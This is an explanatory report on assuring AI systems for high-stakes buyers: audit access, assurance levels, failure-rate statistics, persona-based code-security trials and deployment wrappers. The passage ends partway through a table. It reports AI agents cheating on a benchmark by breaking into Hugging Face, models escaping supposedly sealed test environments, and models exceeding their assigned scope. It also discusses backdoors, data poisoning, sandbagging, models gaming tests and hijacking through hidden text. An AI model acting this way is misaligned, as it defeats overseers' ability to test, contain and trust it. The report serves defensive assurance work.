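# Assuring AI systems for high-stakes use: training disclosure, audit rights and models trained from scratch

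## What it means to assure an AI system

AI assurance means establishing, with evidence that others can check, that an AI system has the properties claimed for it. It is needed because a hospital, a bank or a defence ministry now usually rents or downloads a large model from another company and knows little about how it was made. The buyer can test the model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs (black-box testing). It can also put a deployment wrapper around the model (isolated hosting, filters, limited permissions, logging and human approval). These measures may be enough for many uses.

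For high-stakes work, a buyer can go further and ask for training disclosure, meaning information about the data, earlier models and procedures the developer used to make the model. It can also negotiate an audit right, which lets the buyer or its agents inspect the developer's model, records or premises, or interview its staff. Specialists can examine the model's internals or check the training records against the finished model. A buyer that trusts no existing model can pay for one trained from scratch, which inherits nothing from any other model. These practices are new, and practitioners do not yet agree on what to call them.

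### Claim, argument and evidence

Assurance means justified confidence in a stated claim about a system, based on evidence and an argument that links the evidence to the claim. "This model is safe" is too vague to assure, because no evidence could settle it. A hospital that wants software to draft its discharge letters could make the narrower claim that the tool gets a drug dose wrong in fewer than one letter in a thousand.

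Suppose the hospital's pharmacists check 3,000 drafted letters and find no wrong dose. If the true error rate were one in a thousand, the chance of 3,000 clean letters in a row would be 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5%. That is decent support for the claim, but only by way of an argument with several premises:

- The 3,000 letters resemble the ones the tool will draft next year.
- The pharmacists would have noticed a wrong dose.
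- The model in service next year is the model they checked.
- The model behaves the same way when nobody is checking it.

The hospital can investigate the first two premises itself. For the third, it depends on the developer, who may update the model without notice. The fourth concerns what training put into the model, and more letters of the same kind do not settle it. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write out such arguments in full, as a safety case, so that a sceptic can attack each premise separately.

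Sales material often fails to distinguish between tests, evaluations, audits and certificates. A test gives a system an input and compares the result with an expected one. An evaluation is broader. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), evaluators typically put a series of questions or scenarios to a system and analyse the responses to learn what it can do or whether it misbehaves, though some evaluations look at a company's safety procedures instead. In an audit, a qualified party compares an organisation's systems, records and claims with a standard and reports whether they meet it. A certificate may follow, recording that something met a named standard on a given date. The certificate itself contains no evidence, so a buyer who accepts one is relying on the audit and should ask to read the report.

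Each of these can be sound and still fail to support the claim a buyer cares about. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control over AI, told NPR that it is hard to ensure that evaluation results mean much outside the test settings. This difficulty casts doubt on the first premise in the hospital's list.

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) borrows its distinction between audit and assurance from accounting, where an audit checks a firm's statements against its records and an assurance engagement also examines the processes that produced those records. In the paper's usage, an AI audit examines outcomes, mostly after deployment, to find what is wrong. Assurance covers both process and outcomes throughout the system's life. Audits are a large part of it, but it also includes working with the developer on repairs. The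 researchers tried their method on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and they describe the results as early evidence. Other writers use "audit" for all of this, so a buyer comparing two reports should check whether anyone examined the process rather than rely on the term used.

### How a developer makes a model

A large language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers called weights. The developer sets these weights by training the network, not by writing them by hand.

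The developer first gathers text, code and images from the web, licensed archives and, increasingly, the outputs of other models, then filters out duplicates and unwanted material. The collection is too large for people to read.

In pretraining the network learns to predict the next token, a word or a piece of one. For a text made of tokens x₁ to x_T, the training program computes a loss:

L(θ) = −Σ log p_θ(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1})

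Here θ is the weights, and p_θ is the probability the network assigned to the token that came next in the text. The program adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then moves to the next batch of text, and continues for weeks or months on thousands of chips. The developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. At the end the network can continue almost any text, but it does not reliably follow instructions.

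Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. People write example answers for it to imitate. Reinforcement learning adjusts its weights to favour answers that people or other models rate highly, or solutions that pass an automated check, such as code that passes its tests. Developers also train the model to refuse dangerous requests at this stage.

Training produces a file of weights. A developer can start from someone else's weights, often those of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, usually without the training data. The lineage of a set of weights is the chain of earlier models and components it descends from, and a fault in any of them can carry over into later models. A model trained from scratch has no such lineage, because all its weights start from random values.

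Customers rarely use a model's weights alone. The deployed system also includes standing instructions, input and output filters, search, memory, tools, and sometimes a router that sends different requests to different models. Changing any of these can change what the system does, even if the weights stay the same.

Reading the source code does not help much in assuring an AI system. Reviewers of ordinary software can work out what a program will do from its source code, but from the code for a training run they can learn only how the weights were produced, not what the weights do.

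### Four ways in for a serious fault

The first is honest error, such as a filter that lets the wrong material through or ratings that reward the wrong thing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) cites two reviews of widely used training datasets that found hateful, sexual and child-abuse content others had overlooked. Nobody had concealed this content, so inspecting the datasets was enough to find it.

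Outsiders can also tamper with the training data. An attacker can publish web pages or code that a developer's crawler is likely to collect, written so that the model learns a bad response to a particular cue. Casper and colleagues consider this risk, called data poisoning, especially important for systems trained on internet data. A developer whose data has been poisoned may give an auditor full access without knowing that anything is wrong.

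A fault planted deliberately by the developer or an insider is worse for the auditor, because whoever planted it may also supply the evidence. An employee, or a company under pressure from a state, could train in a backdoor, the deliberate form of hidden behaviour, which appears only under conditions a tester is unlikely to produce. The auditor can then rely less on every document from that developer.

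Finally, training can unintentionally produce a model that behaves differently under test than in real use. Unintended behaviour in general is well documented. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts two cases from 2026, both of which arose during tests. Agents at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Claude models, made by Anthropic, got out of supposedly sealed test environments and into the systems of outside organisations. A model that misbehaved only in real use would be much harder to catch. Anthropic, at least, treats this as a real possibility. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), it wants outside evaluators who can recognise a failed evaluation, for example one in which the model only pretends to be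 aligned with its developer's aims.

### What an auditor can see

How many of these faults an auditor can find depends heavily on access. Casper and colleagues distinguish four kinds.

**Black-box access** lets the auditor send inputs and read outputs. The auditor can show that a failure exists by finding an input that triggers it, but cannot rule out failures without further assumptions, because there are far too many possible inputs to test them all.

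**Grey-box access** adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gave to each possible next token. These probabilities reveal harmful answers the model could have given but didn't. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 100 times out of 100, but the probabilities show a 0.5% chance of compliance each time. Such a model would refuse all 100 requests about 60% of the time (0.995^100 ≈ 0.6), yet it would comply with about 5,000 of a million such requests.

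**White-box access** lets an auditor examine a model's weights, activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to an answer) and gradients (how the output would shift if those numbers changed), and fine-tune the model (train it further). It can reveal things about a model that its outputs do not show. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor who suspects that a model panders to its users' politics. Without white-box access, the auditor can only collect answers and look for pandering. With it, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from the activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence that the model will not pander in this way. They warn that such methods are imperfect. Fine-tuning is cruder but often effective. Training on a small number of harmful examples can bring back abilities that safety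 training had suppressed.

**Outside-the-box access** means information about how the developer made the model and runs it, such as training data, code, documents and internal test results. It can reveal where a fault came from, or that the developer had already run the relevant test and got an unwelcome result. This access is separate from the other kinds, so an auditor may have all the weights of an open-weight model but no records, or full records but no model to query.

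Developers object that deep access raises the risk of theft. Casper and colleagues respond by proposing "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run whatever procedure they like on the model through an interface while the weights stay on the developer's servers. They note that designing an interface that is both flexible and secure enough is an open research problem. The older alternative is for auditors to work on site in a secure room, as nuclear inspectors already do.

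The description should also include how long the auditor had, because an auditor with full white-box access for three days may well learn less than one with partial access for two months. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) treats model access, information and time separately, and combines the first two into levels that run from AL1 (black-box access with minimal information) to AL3 (white-box access with comprehensive information). It notes that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

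The colour labels are also used inconsistently. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information, while the assurance scheme described next includes the raw scores behind those probabilities in a package it labels black-box. So a contract or audit report should list what the auditor could do.

### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) proposed a scale for the confidence that an audit can give. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, heads the institute, and MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) counts 47 co-authors on the proposal. The scale is the most detailed one available, but it comes from an organization that campaigns for independent audits, as Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) reports.

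The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) apply to audits of frontier developers, meaning those whose models are at most about a year behind the best. A level describes how far a sceptical outsider can rely on the auditor's conclusion, not how safe the developer is. An auditor could conclude at a very high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are poor.

| Level | Access | Duration | Taken on trust | Cannot detect |
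|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Queries to several versions of the model, with its written reasoning and token scores, and with safety filters on or off; a few internal documents | A few weeks to a few months | Most of what the company states | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems or training runs; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box access; samples of logs and training data; records of computing use; safety cases; staff interviews | Months at least | That the samples are representative and the company is not actively deceiving the auditor | Problems in unsampled areas; long-running concealment; undisclosed training runs; sophisticated fraud |
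| AAL-3, high | White-box access to all models; training data; detailed computing accounts; authority to examine anything | Several years, with continuous monitoring | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | Very sophisticated deception through compromised monitoring or collusion; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | All of the above, with tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections and several independent teams | Continuous | Very little, mainly that well-studied cryptography holds | Entirely new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in that cryptography |

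The big step is from AAL-2 to AAL-3, because only the upper two levels are designed to detect deceit. Audits at the lower two can catch mistakes and sloppiness. At AAL-2, for example, auditors rerun a sample of the company's own evaluations and check that the model they examined is the one in service. At AAL-3, there are several accredited auditors, and someone other than the company pays them. AAL-4 uses methods from arms control, including destroying sample chips to look for tampering and paying bounties to whistleblowers.

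Higher levels also guard against what AVERI calls abstraction errors, where an audit is accurate about what it examined but misleading about the company as a whole. For example, the flagship product may be well controlled while an internal model runs with fewer safeguards. Someone may relax a filter after the audit. Components that are safe alone may be unsafe together, and a company may defend its public interface well but protect the model's weights badly.

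The scale handles the four sources of fault unevenly. It works best against honest error, where even AAL-1 helps, and against dishonest developers, where the upper levels help. It is less suited to data poisoning, because the developer's honesty is irrelevant there. An AAL-2 auditor who sees samples of the training data could easily miss a small poisoned part, and an AAL-3 auditor who can see all of it still has to recognise it. For behaviour that changes under test, AAL-2 includes a search for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance on evaluations, and AAL-3 adds extensive study of the model's internals. But AVERI lists unknown weaknesses in the best current alignment techniques among the doubts that remain at AAL-3, and even a completely honest company may have a model that nobody fully understands.

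AVERI estimates, with very high uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at higher levels several million dollars a year. It recommends AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 it judged AAL-1 achievable immediately and AAL-2 achievable by the middle of the year with some investment. It considered AAL-3 at least very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible at that time. It tentatively expected them to become achievable in early and late 2027 respectively, assuming significant investment started soon.

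### How much access evaluators get

AVERI surveyed the field in December 2025 and found that most evaluators had only black-box access, and many had no more access than an ordinary customer. They rarely if ever received training data or model internals. A month later, Charnock and colleagues found much the same, and also that evaluators often could not verify the information they did receive.

Leading AI companies have since agreed to give outsiders more access. After the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to take in "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company. Anthropic first chose the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide points out that Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, which will pay it directly for the evaluation. Anthropic made a stronger arrangement in mid-October with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Infobae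 reports that six METR researchers now have company laptops, office space and internal tools on a par with those of Anthropic's own risk staff. Anthropic withholds customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. It cannot veto what METR publishes, though it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance.

This arrangement is probably AAL-2 on the AVERI scale, with some features of AAL-3. The staff access is unusually broad, but AAL-3 calls for several auditors over several years with authority to examine anything, and an auditor who is not allowed to see the architecture lacks that authority. METR is also the only evaluator on those terms. At the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers, an evaluator carries out a limited review and needs the company's approval to publish. All of this access is voluntary, and in October the two companies were still negotiating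 its terms with other evaluators, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Laws that compel access are only beginning to appear.

### Choosing a level for two uses

In the hospital letters example, the likely harms are a wrong dose or a missing allergy, and a doctor reads each letter before it goes out. Few people would gain by sabotaging the tool, so the main worry is accidental error. AAL-1 is therefore a reasonable demand to make of the developer, along with one check from AAL-2, that the model in service is the one the auditor examined. AVERI's audits cover large-scale risks on the developer's side, not whether the doses are right, so the hospital's pharmacists still have to check letters drawn from its own records. If the hospital later wanted to send letters without a doctor reading them, the case for a full AAL-2 audit would be much stronger.

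A strategically sensitive use is one in which a capable state would gain if the system failed or worked against its users. One example is a model that helps officers interpret missile-warning data from satellites and radar. A missed launch or a false alarm could be catastrophic within minutes, so the claim to assure is that the model will neither conceal a real launch nor report a false one under any conditions an adversary can arrange. Testing provides only weak evidence for this, because there are no real attacks on record and a backdoor could stay inactive in every simulation. AAL-1 and AAL-2 assume that nobody is actively deceiving the auditor, which is what is in doubt here. AAL-3 still leaves compromised hardware and collusion undetected, and AVERI says that a very sceptical party would not rely on it when the stakes are very high.

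That leaves AAL-4, which no developer can yet offer. A ministry that wanted to use the model today would have to make a narrower claim that weaker evidence could support. For example, it could use the model to sort recorded data after an exercise and keep it out of the live warning chain.

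## What outside testing and deployment wrappers can show

A buyer can test a model from outside and build a wrapper around it without any help from the developer. Often the buyer has little other evidence. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the research firm SemiAnalysis found published safety results for only 31 of 857 models that nine leading Chinese AI companies released between 2021 and September 2026. The companies may have run other tests privately, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable count for American developers.

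An electricity grid operator might want to use a downloaded coding model to write internal software, such as the console its administrators use to manage staff accounts. The operator's main worry would be that the model will write code an attacker can exploit.

### Running a black-box test

The operator starts by drawing test tasks from its own backlog, in roughly the proportions it expects next year, and wording the requests as its programmers would. Small differences in wording or language can matter a lot. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. CAISI found heavy censorship in the model's Chinese answers and relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so a tester who sampled only English prompts would have missed most of it.

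The tasks should also be new to the model, because its training data may include well-known tests and their answers. Max Fenkell of Scale AI, which builds tests with CAISI, makes this point in FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. Scale kept the questions in its new chemistry benchmark private for that reason.

Next, the operator should define failure before seeing any results, and precisely enough that two reviewers would agree on each case. "Insecure code" is too vague, but "a flaw that a security tester can exploit from an ordinary user account" would do. The definition should also cover how the model reached its answer. When the security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, the model reached some correct answers by cheating, as Pogorelec reports in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A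 tester who scored only the answers would have counted those runs as successes.

Then the operator runs each task several times, checks each output against the definition and counts the failures. The repeated runs are needed because models usually generate text partly at random, so the same request can produce sound code once and flawed code the next time.

### The zero-failure bound

The calculation for the hospital's 3,000 letters works for any number of trials. If the operator runs n independent trials and the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is

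P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n

The 95% upper limit, the highest rate that remains plausible after n clean trials, is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%. At any higher rate, the operator would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

For 2,800 clean trials, the limit is 3/2,800, or about 0.1%. If the model writes 10,000 pieces of code a year, the operator cannot rule out that about ten of them have an exploitable flaw. That may be acceptable for an internal phone directory, but probably not for software that opens and closes circuit breakers.

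Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If a security tester needs ten minutes to check each output, that is 500,000 hours, or nearly 300 years of full-time work for one person. Automated checks are much faster, but the result then depends on the checker detecting every failure. One failure in n trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate from about 3/n to about 4.7/n, and two failures raise it to about 6.3/n.

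The formula also requires independent trials, a condition that is easy to violate. An operator that runs 28 different tasks 100 times each has 2,800 results but only 28 samples of its own work. If the model tends to get a given task always right or always wrong, the correct limit is closer to 10% than 0.1%. Repeated runs can measure how much the model varies on one task, but they cannot replace a wide range of tasks.

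### Why the bound does not cover hidden behaviour

The bound applies to inputs like those in the test, but hidden behaviour depends on inputs that the test never or almost never includes.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that makes the model write exploitable code under one particular condition, and that this condition turns up once in a billion test inputs. The chance that a million tests meet it even once is

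1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.001

or about 0.1%. The other 99.9% of the time, the operator sees a million clean results and calculates an upper limit of three failures in a million. That limit is correct for inputs drawn the way the operator drew them. But whoever planted the backdoor can choose when the condition occurs, so in real use it may turn up on exactly the day that suits an attacker. A failure rate measured on ordinary inputs does not predict that.

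Running more tests of the same kind hardly helps. If the condition occurs once in a billion trials, the operator would need about 3 billion trials to have a 95% chance of meeting it once, and the operator does not know whether the rate is one in a billion or one in a trillion. Detecting backdoors also has theoretical limits, which a later section covers. Models can also behave differently when they recognise a test, and Chinese models have nearly caught up with American ones in recognising tests, according to Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*.

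A tester can do better by guessing the condition that triggers the bad behavior. If the worry is that a model behaves worse for certain users, the tester can name those users in half the trials and compare the results. This works even if the condition is rare in ordinary use, but only if the tester thinks to test for it.

### The Booz Allen trials

In May 2026, the American defence contractor Booz Allen Hamilton ran a test of this kind, mainly to find out whether a model writes weaker code when the work appears to be for the US government. Its report, *What's in America's Code?* (2026), describes more than 2,800 trials of five coding models, four Chinese and one American, which together wrote about 460,000 lines of code.

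Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code? (Technical Appendix)* describes how testers changed only the standing instruction while keeping the task the same, for example to build an internal admin console with logins, user management and activity logs. The neutral version described the model as a helpful assistant that generates code, and the government version added "for a United States federal agency". Other versions named a bank, a power-grid operator, a Uyghur human rights group or, as a harmless control, a football fan site. The testers repeated key tests up to 15 times and used several methods to score the code for exploitable flaws.

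They also asked the models to build tools for US agencies on subjects politically sensitive in China, and counted refusals. The table combines Booz Allen's scores with the refusal rates in Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software*.

| Model | Developer | Change in vulnerability score with the government persona | Refusals on sensitive US government tasks |
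|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | Alibaba (China) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | MiniMax (China) | Up, by 20% at most | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | DeepSeek (China) | Up, by 20% at most | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 | Moonshot (China) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic (US) | −18% | 2% |

An operator planning to use Qwen3-Coder for government work should want an explanation for its striking result. But country of origin does not explain all the results in the table. Kimi K2.5, also a Chinese model, had the lowest vulnerability score of the five, which included an American model, and it wrote equally secure code for both kinds of user. Booz Allen acknowledges that Kimi did best, though its summary describes Chinese models as less secure in general.

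Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally and that it saw no model insert a backdoor. It calls the results a snapshot from a single experiment, and the published findings cover only English prompts. The firm also has a commercial interest. As Help Net Security points out, it sells AI evaluation services and government technology work, and its report recommends keeping Chinese models out of government and critical infrastructure.

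The results also call for caution because the models refused so often that the testers scored only 1,016 of 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities. That is about 200 per model on average, spread over many combinations of task and persona, and the appendix does not give the number of runs behind each percentage. The published scores also compare the federal-agency instruction only with no added phrase. Without scores for a French ministry or the football fan site, for example, a reader cannot tell whether the effect is specific to the American government or would occur with any named customer. According to the appendix, every Chinese developer's model refused the China-related version of each paired task every time, which is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's average refusal rate of 8%.

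The trials are still useful as a method. Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners and ordinary code review missed many of the flaws, which only security testing found. A buyer that relied on scanners alone would have accepted the code. Booz Allen also warns that most corporate acceptance tests try each prompt once, which is a poor way to detect a shift in average quality. Suppose a model writes an exploitable flaw in 10% of programs for a neutral user and 20% for a government one. To meet the usual statistical standards (an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm), a tester needs about 200 programs for each user, and would often miss the difference with only 15.

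Testers should also keep the reasoning that some models write before they answer. In one run, MiniMax M2.5 cited a rule against military work in its reasoning and then wrote the missile-telemetry code anyway, with more errors than usual, including references to six nonexistent software libraries. The answer alone would have looked like ordinary compliance. One run proves little, but the testers learned from the reasoning where to look next.

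### Government evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Its published evaluations in 2026 mostly measure how capable Chinese models are and how easily people could misuse them. In April it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the best American models, as Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports. A month later, Booz Allen tested the same model and found that it wrote somewhat weaker code for government users. The two results concern different properties, so nobody could have predicted either one from the other.

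CAISI's more detailed *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covers an open-weight model released in June 2026, which CAISI judged probably the most capable of that type at the time. The results on agent hijacking, in which text hidden in an email or document leads the model to carry out an attacker's task, matter most to the grid operator. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. When it used an automated system to develop attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 appeared to withstand these longer than other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Testing only the public attacks would have overstated the model's resistance to hijacking.

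The safeguard results were similarly mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but none of the ten tasks that asked it to develop working exploits without that framing. The refusal rate therefore depended on how testers framed the request, which a single safety score would have hidden.

In July CAISI and its British counterpart, UK AISI, tested another Moonshot model, Kimi K3, but only for cyber capability. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network with no active defenders. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one of ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. According to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.3 followed on 17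 September and also dealt with cyber capabilities.

None of this is evidence for or against hidden behaviour. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists possible backdoors in adversaries' systems among the things the centre is to evaluate. But the GLM-5.2 assessment covers capability, agent security and safeguards, with no search for backdoors, and the work on Kimi K3 was narrower still. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), reporting jointly with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, found that the behaviour of Chinese models can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The committee is a political body with a strong view of China, but the arithmetic supports this finding and would apply equally to an American model.

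### What each part of a wrapper does

Testing leaves some failures possible, so the operator also wants to limit the damage they do. With a deployment wrapper, the operator has to show only that the harm stays within bounds when the model fails, not that the model will never fail. This works well for harm the model causes directly, such as by deleting records, but much less well for harm that comes from people trusting what the model wrote.

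Hosting the model on its own servers lets the operator keep its code and requests away from the developer. It also fixes the version, since nobody outside can update or withdraw the model. It does not change the weights, so whatever training put into them remains. The operator also takes on more work. eWeek's *Z.ai's GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* lists access control, logging, monitoring, adversarial testing and the enforcement of usage policy, much of which a commercial provider would otherwise handle. The download does not include the provider's filters, and CAISI warns that people who host an open-weight model can get round its built-in safeguards. The operator therefore has to consider misuse by its own staff.

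Network isolation cuts the servers off from the internet and from the operator's other systems. If the isolation holds, the model cannot send data out or attack other systems. The operator has to test the isolation, since the Claude models mentioned in the previous section got out of test environments that were supposedly sealed. Even perfect isolation does not stop people from taking the model's output out to use it. A programmer who copies a login routine from the isolated server into the live system also copies any flaw in it.

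Limited permissions give the model only the access a task requires. For the admin console, that might be a copy of one code repository, with no passwords and no ability to deploy code. The operator should enforce these limits in the surrounding software as well as stating them in the instructions, because models do not reliably follow instructions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test by the Israeli firm A Security, in which models investigated 100 assigned leads for security holes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found the most, but it also reported findings outside its assigned lead in at least 4.5% of cases, against under 2.5% for the others. This was a vendor's test with three runs per model, so the ranking may not hold up, but even a rate of 2% would be far too high if the instruction were the only barrier. *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges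 greater attention to AI safety*, in the state-run Global Times, reports a similar result from the Chinese evaluator Fangcun, which found that DeepSeek's 4.1 version was safer than its predecessors but sometimes put finishing the task ahead of its restrictions.

Permissions do not help with harm inside the permitted area. A model that may edit the login code can weaken the login code.

Filters check inputs and outputs for known kinds of trouble, such as a password in an answer or a call to a function with a known weakness. They catch common mistakes well and with little effort. They miss faults that nobody specified in advance, and subtly weak code often contains nothing a filter would recognise. When serious faults are rare, making a filter stricter can also produce far more false alarms than true ones. Suppose one output in 10,000 has a serious flaw, and the filter catches 90% of such flaws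 but also flags 1% of sound outputs. For every 10,000 outputs, it will raise on average about 100 false alarms and 0.9 true ones. The staff who handle the alarms will soon expect them to be false.

Human approval requires a person to accept each output before it takes effect. This protects well against obvious errors, such as a command to shut down a substation for no reason. It is much weaker against plausible but wrong advice. An engineer checking the model's explanation of a power transformer fault may have to redo the whole diagnosis, and few people will do that under time pressure. Subtly weak code is probably also hard to catch, since flaws got past ordinary review in the Booz Allen trials.

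The operator can at least measure how often its reviewers miss flaws, by planting known flaws among the model's outputs without telling the reviewers which ones. If they catch all 60 planted flaws, the zero-failure bound gives an upper limit of 3/60, or 5%, on the share they miss. That figure holds only for flaws like the planted ones, so the operator should ask a skilled attacker to write them.

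The miss rates of two layers can be multiplied only if each layer misses flaws independently of the other. If a filter misses 10% of flaws and reviewers independently miss 10%, 1% get past both. But code that looks correct tends to deceive both the filter and the reviewers, and someone who planted flaws deliberately would choose ones that do. In the worst case, the reviewers catch nothing that the filter missed, and 10% get through.

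Logging records what people asked, what the model answered and what happened next. It prevents nothing by itself, and an entry for bad advice looks like any other, but it helps once someone discovers a fault. Booz Allen worries that nobody will be able to trace code from an untrusted model once it is in service, but an operator that has recorded which model wrote which lines can find them all and check whether the same fault appears elsewhere. Operators should keep the logs on a system that the model cannot write to, or a misbehaving model could alter them.

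For the admin console, this wrapper would greatly reduce the risk of data theft and runaway actions. The remaining risk is mostly that a flaw passes review and goes into service. The operator can reduce that risk by having its own programmers write the login and password code and using the model only for less sensitive parts, such as exporting reports.

### How configuration changes void earlier results

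Test results apply to one configuration of the weights, the rest of the deployed system, the hosting software and settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words. If any of these changes, the results are evidence about the new system only if someone can argue that the change makes no difference.

The Booz Allen trials show how weak that argument can be. With the six words "for a United States federal agency" added to its instruction, Qwen3-Coder had a vulnerability score more than twice as high. An operator that tested the model with a neutral instruction and then put its own name into the live version would be relying on a test of a different configuration.

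In CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, mathematics scores were also 5–10% lower without a custom prompt that Z.ai supplied. CAISI's scores on a well-known software benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores. It attributes this to differences in instructions, supporting software and the amount of text it allows a model to produce. CAISI ran a compressed copy of the weights on its own servers, and warns that results might differ on Z.ai's own service, especially for security and safeguards. A buyer who plans to use that service therefore cannot assume that CAISI's findings apply to it.

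Before relying on its own results, CAISI also reran two tests that Z.ai had published and checked that its scores matched, which helped rule out a mistake in its setup. Any buyer can take the same precaution.

The operator can record the full configuration at the time of testing, with a digital fingerprint of the weights file (a short code that changes if any part of the file does). A program can compare the live system with this record every day and alert the operator if they differ. The operator then has to decide which test results no longer hold. New weights invalidate all of them. New permissions may not affect the findings on code quality, but the operator has to retest the limits on the model's actions.

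Retesting takes a lot of work, so operators are under pressure to skip it. An operator that needs 2,800 clean trials to support its claim, and that accepts an update every month, needs 2,800 new trials every month. It cannot pool old and new results unless it has good reason to think the update didn't change the relevant behaviour. A quick set of 300 trials after each change is a reasonable first step, but even if all 300 are clean, the upper limit on the failure rate is still 1%, ten times the original figure. For a critical system, it is usually better to accept fewer updates, apart from urgent security fixes, and test each one properly.

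All this assumes that the operator knows when something has changed. It can check a model on its own servers. The provider of a hosted service, however, may replace the model, compress it or adjust its filters, and the operator would see at most a shift in the answers. Changes are even harder to detect in products that contain a model. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. A supplier of grid software could switch models between releases, and the operator might keep citing tests of a model it no longer uses. The operator has to learn of the switch from the supplier.

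## Getting training disclosure and checking it

The supplier can tell the grid operator which model its software contains, but it may know little about how the developer made that model. The operator needs training disclosure to find that out, and the disclosure can point to causes of problems that nobody would have thought to test for. Because it comes from a company that wants to make a sale, the operator also has to work out which of the claims it can check.

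### What to ask for

The operator should send the supplier a list of specific questions, because broad ones get general answers. It should have the supplier forward any questions it cannot answer to the developer.

- Data sources and dates: which websites, code repositories and licensed collections did the developer use, and when did it copy them? If someone later discovers that an attacker tampered with a repository in March, the operator can work out whether the model learned from the tampered version.
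- Filtering: what did the developer remove, and by what rule? A filter that drops every page about hacking may also drop the pages that explain how to write secure code.
- Data generated by other models: which models wrote training examples, and under what instructions? Their faults can carry over.
- Lineage: which weights did training start from? The brand name does not settle this.
- Post-training steps: what behaviour did the developer reward, who or what did the rating, and which requests did the model learn to refuse?
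- Contractors: which outside firms collected data or wrote and rated answers? Each had a chance to insert something.
- Known incidents: has the developer found poisoned data, leaked test questions or unwanted behaviour during training, and what did it do about them? A developer of large models that reports no incidents at all has probably not looked very hard.

Each answer should include the digital fingerprint of the weights it describes. Otherwise the operator may receive a truthful account of a different model. A written "We don't know" is also useful because it shows the operator the limits of the supplier's knowledge.

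### The disclosure ladder

*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sorts data disclosure into five levels. The developer only describes its data at the lower two levels and gives some form of access to it at the upper three. The table applies these levels to questions a buyer might have.

| Level | What the developer provides | A question it can answer | How an outsider could check |
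|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, dataset information | Size, sources and processing; whether the data include personal, copyrighted or model-generated material | Did the developer say it removed test questions from the data? | Hardly at all by querying the model |
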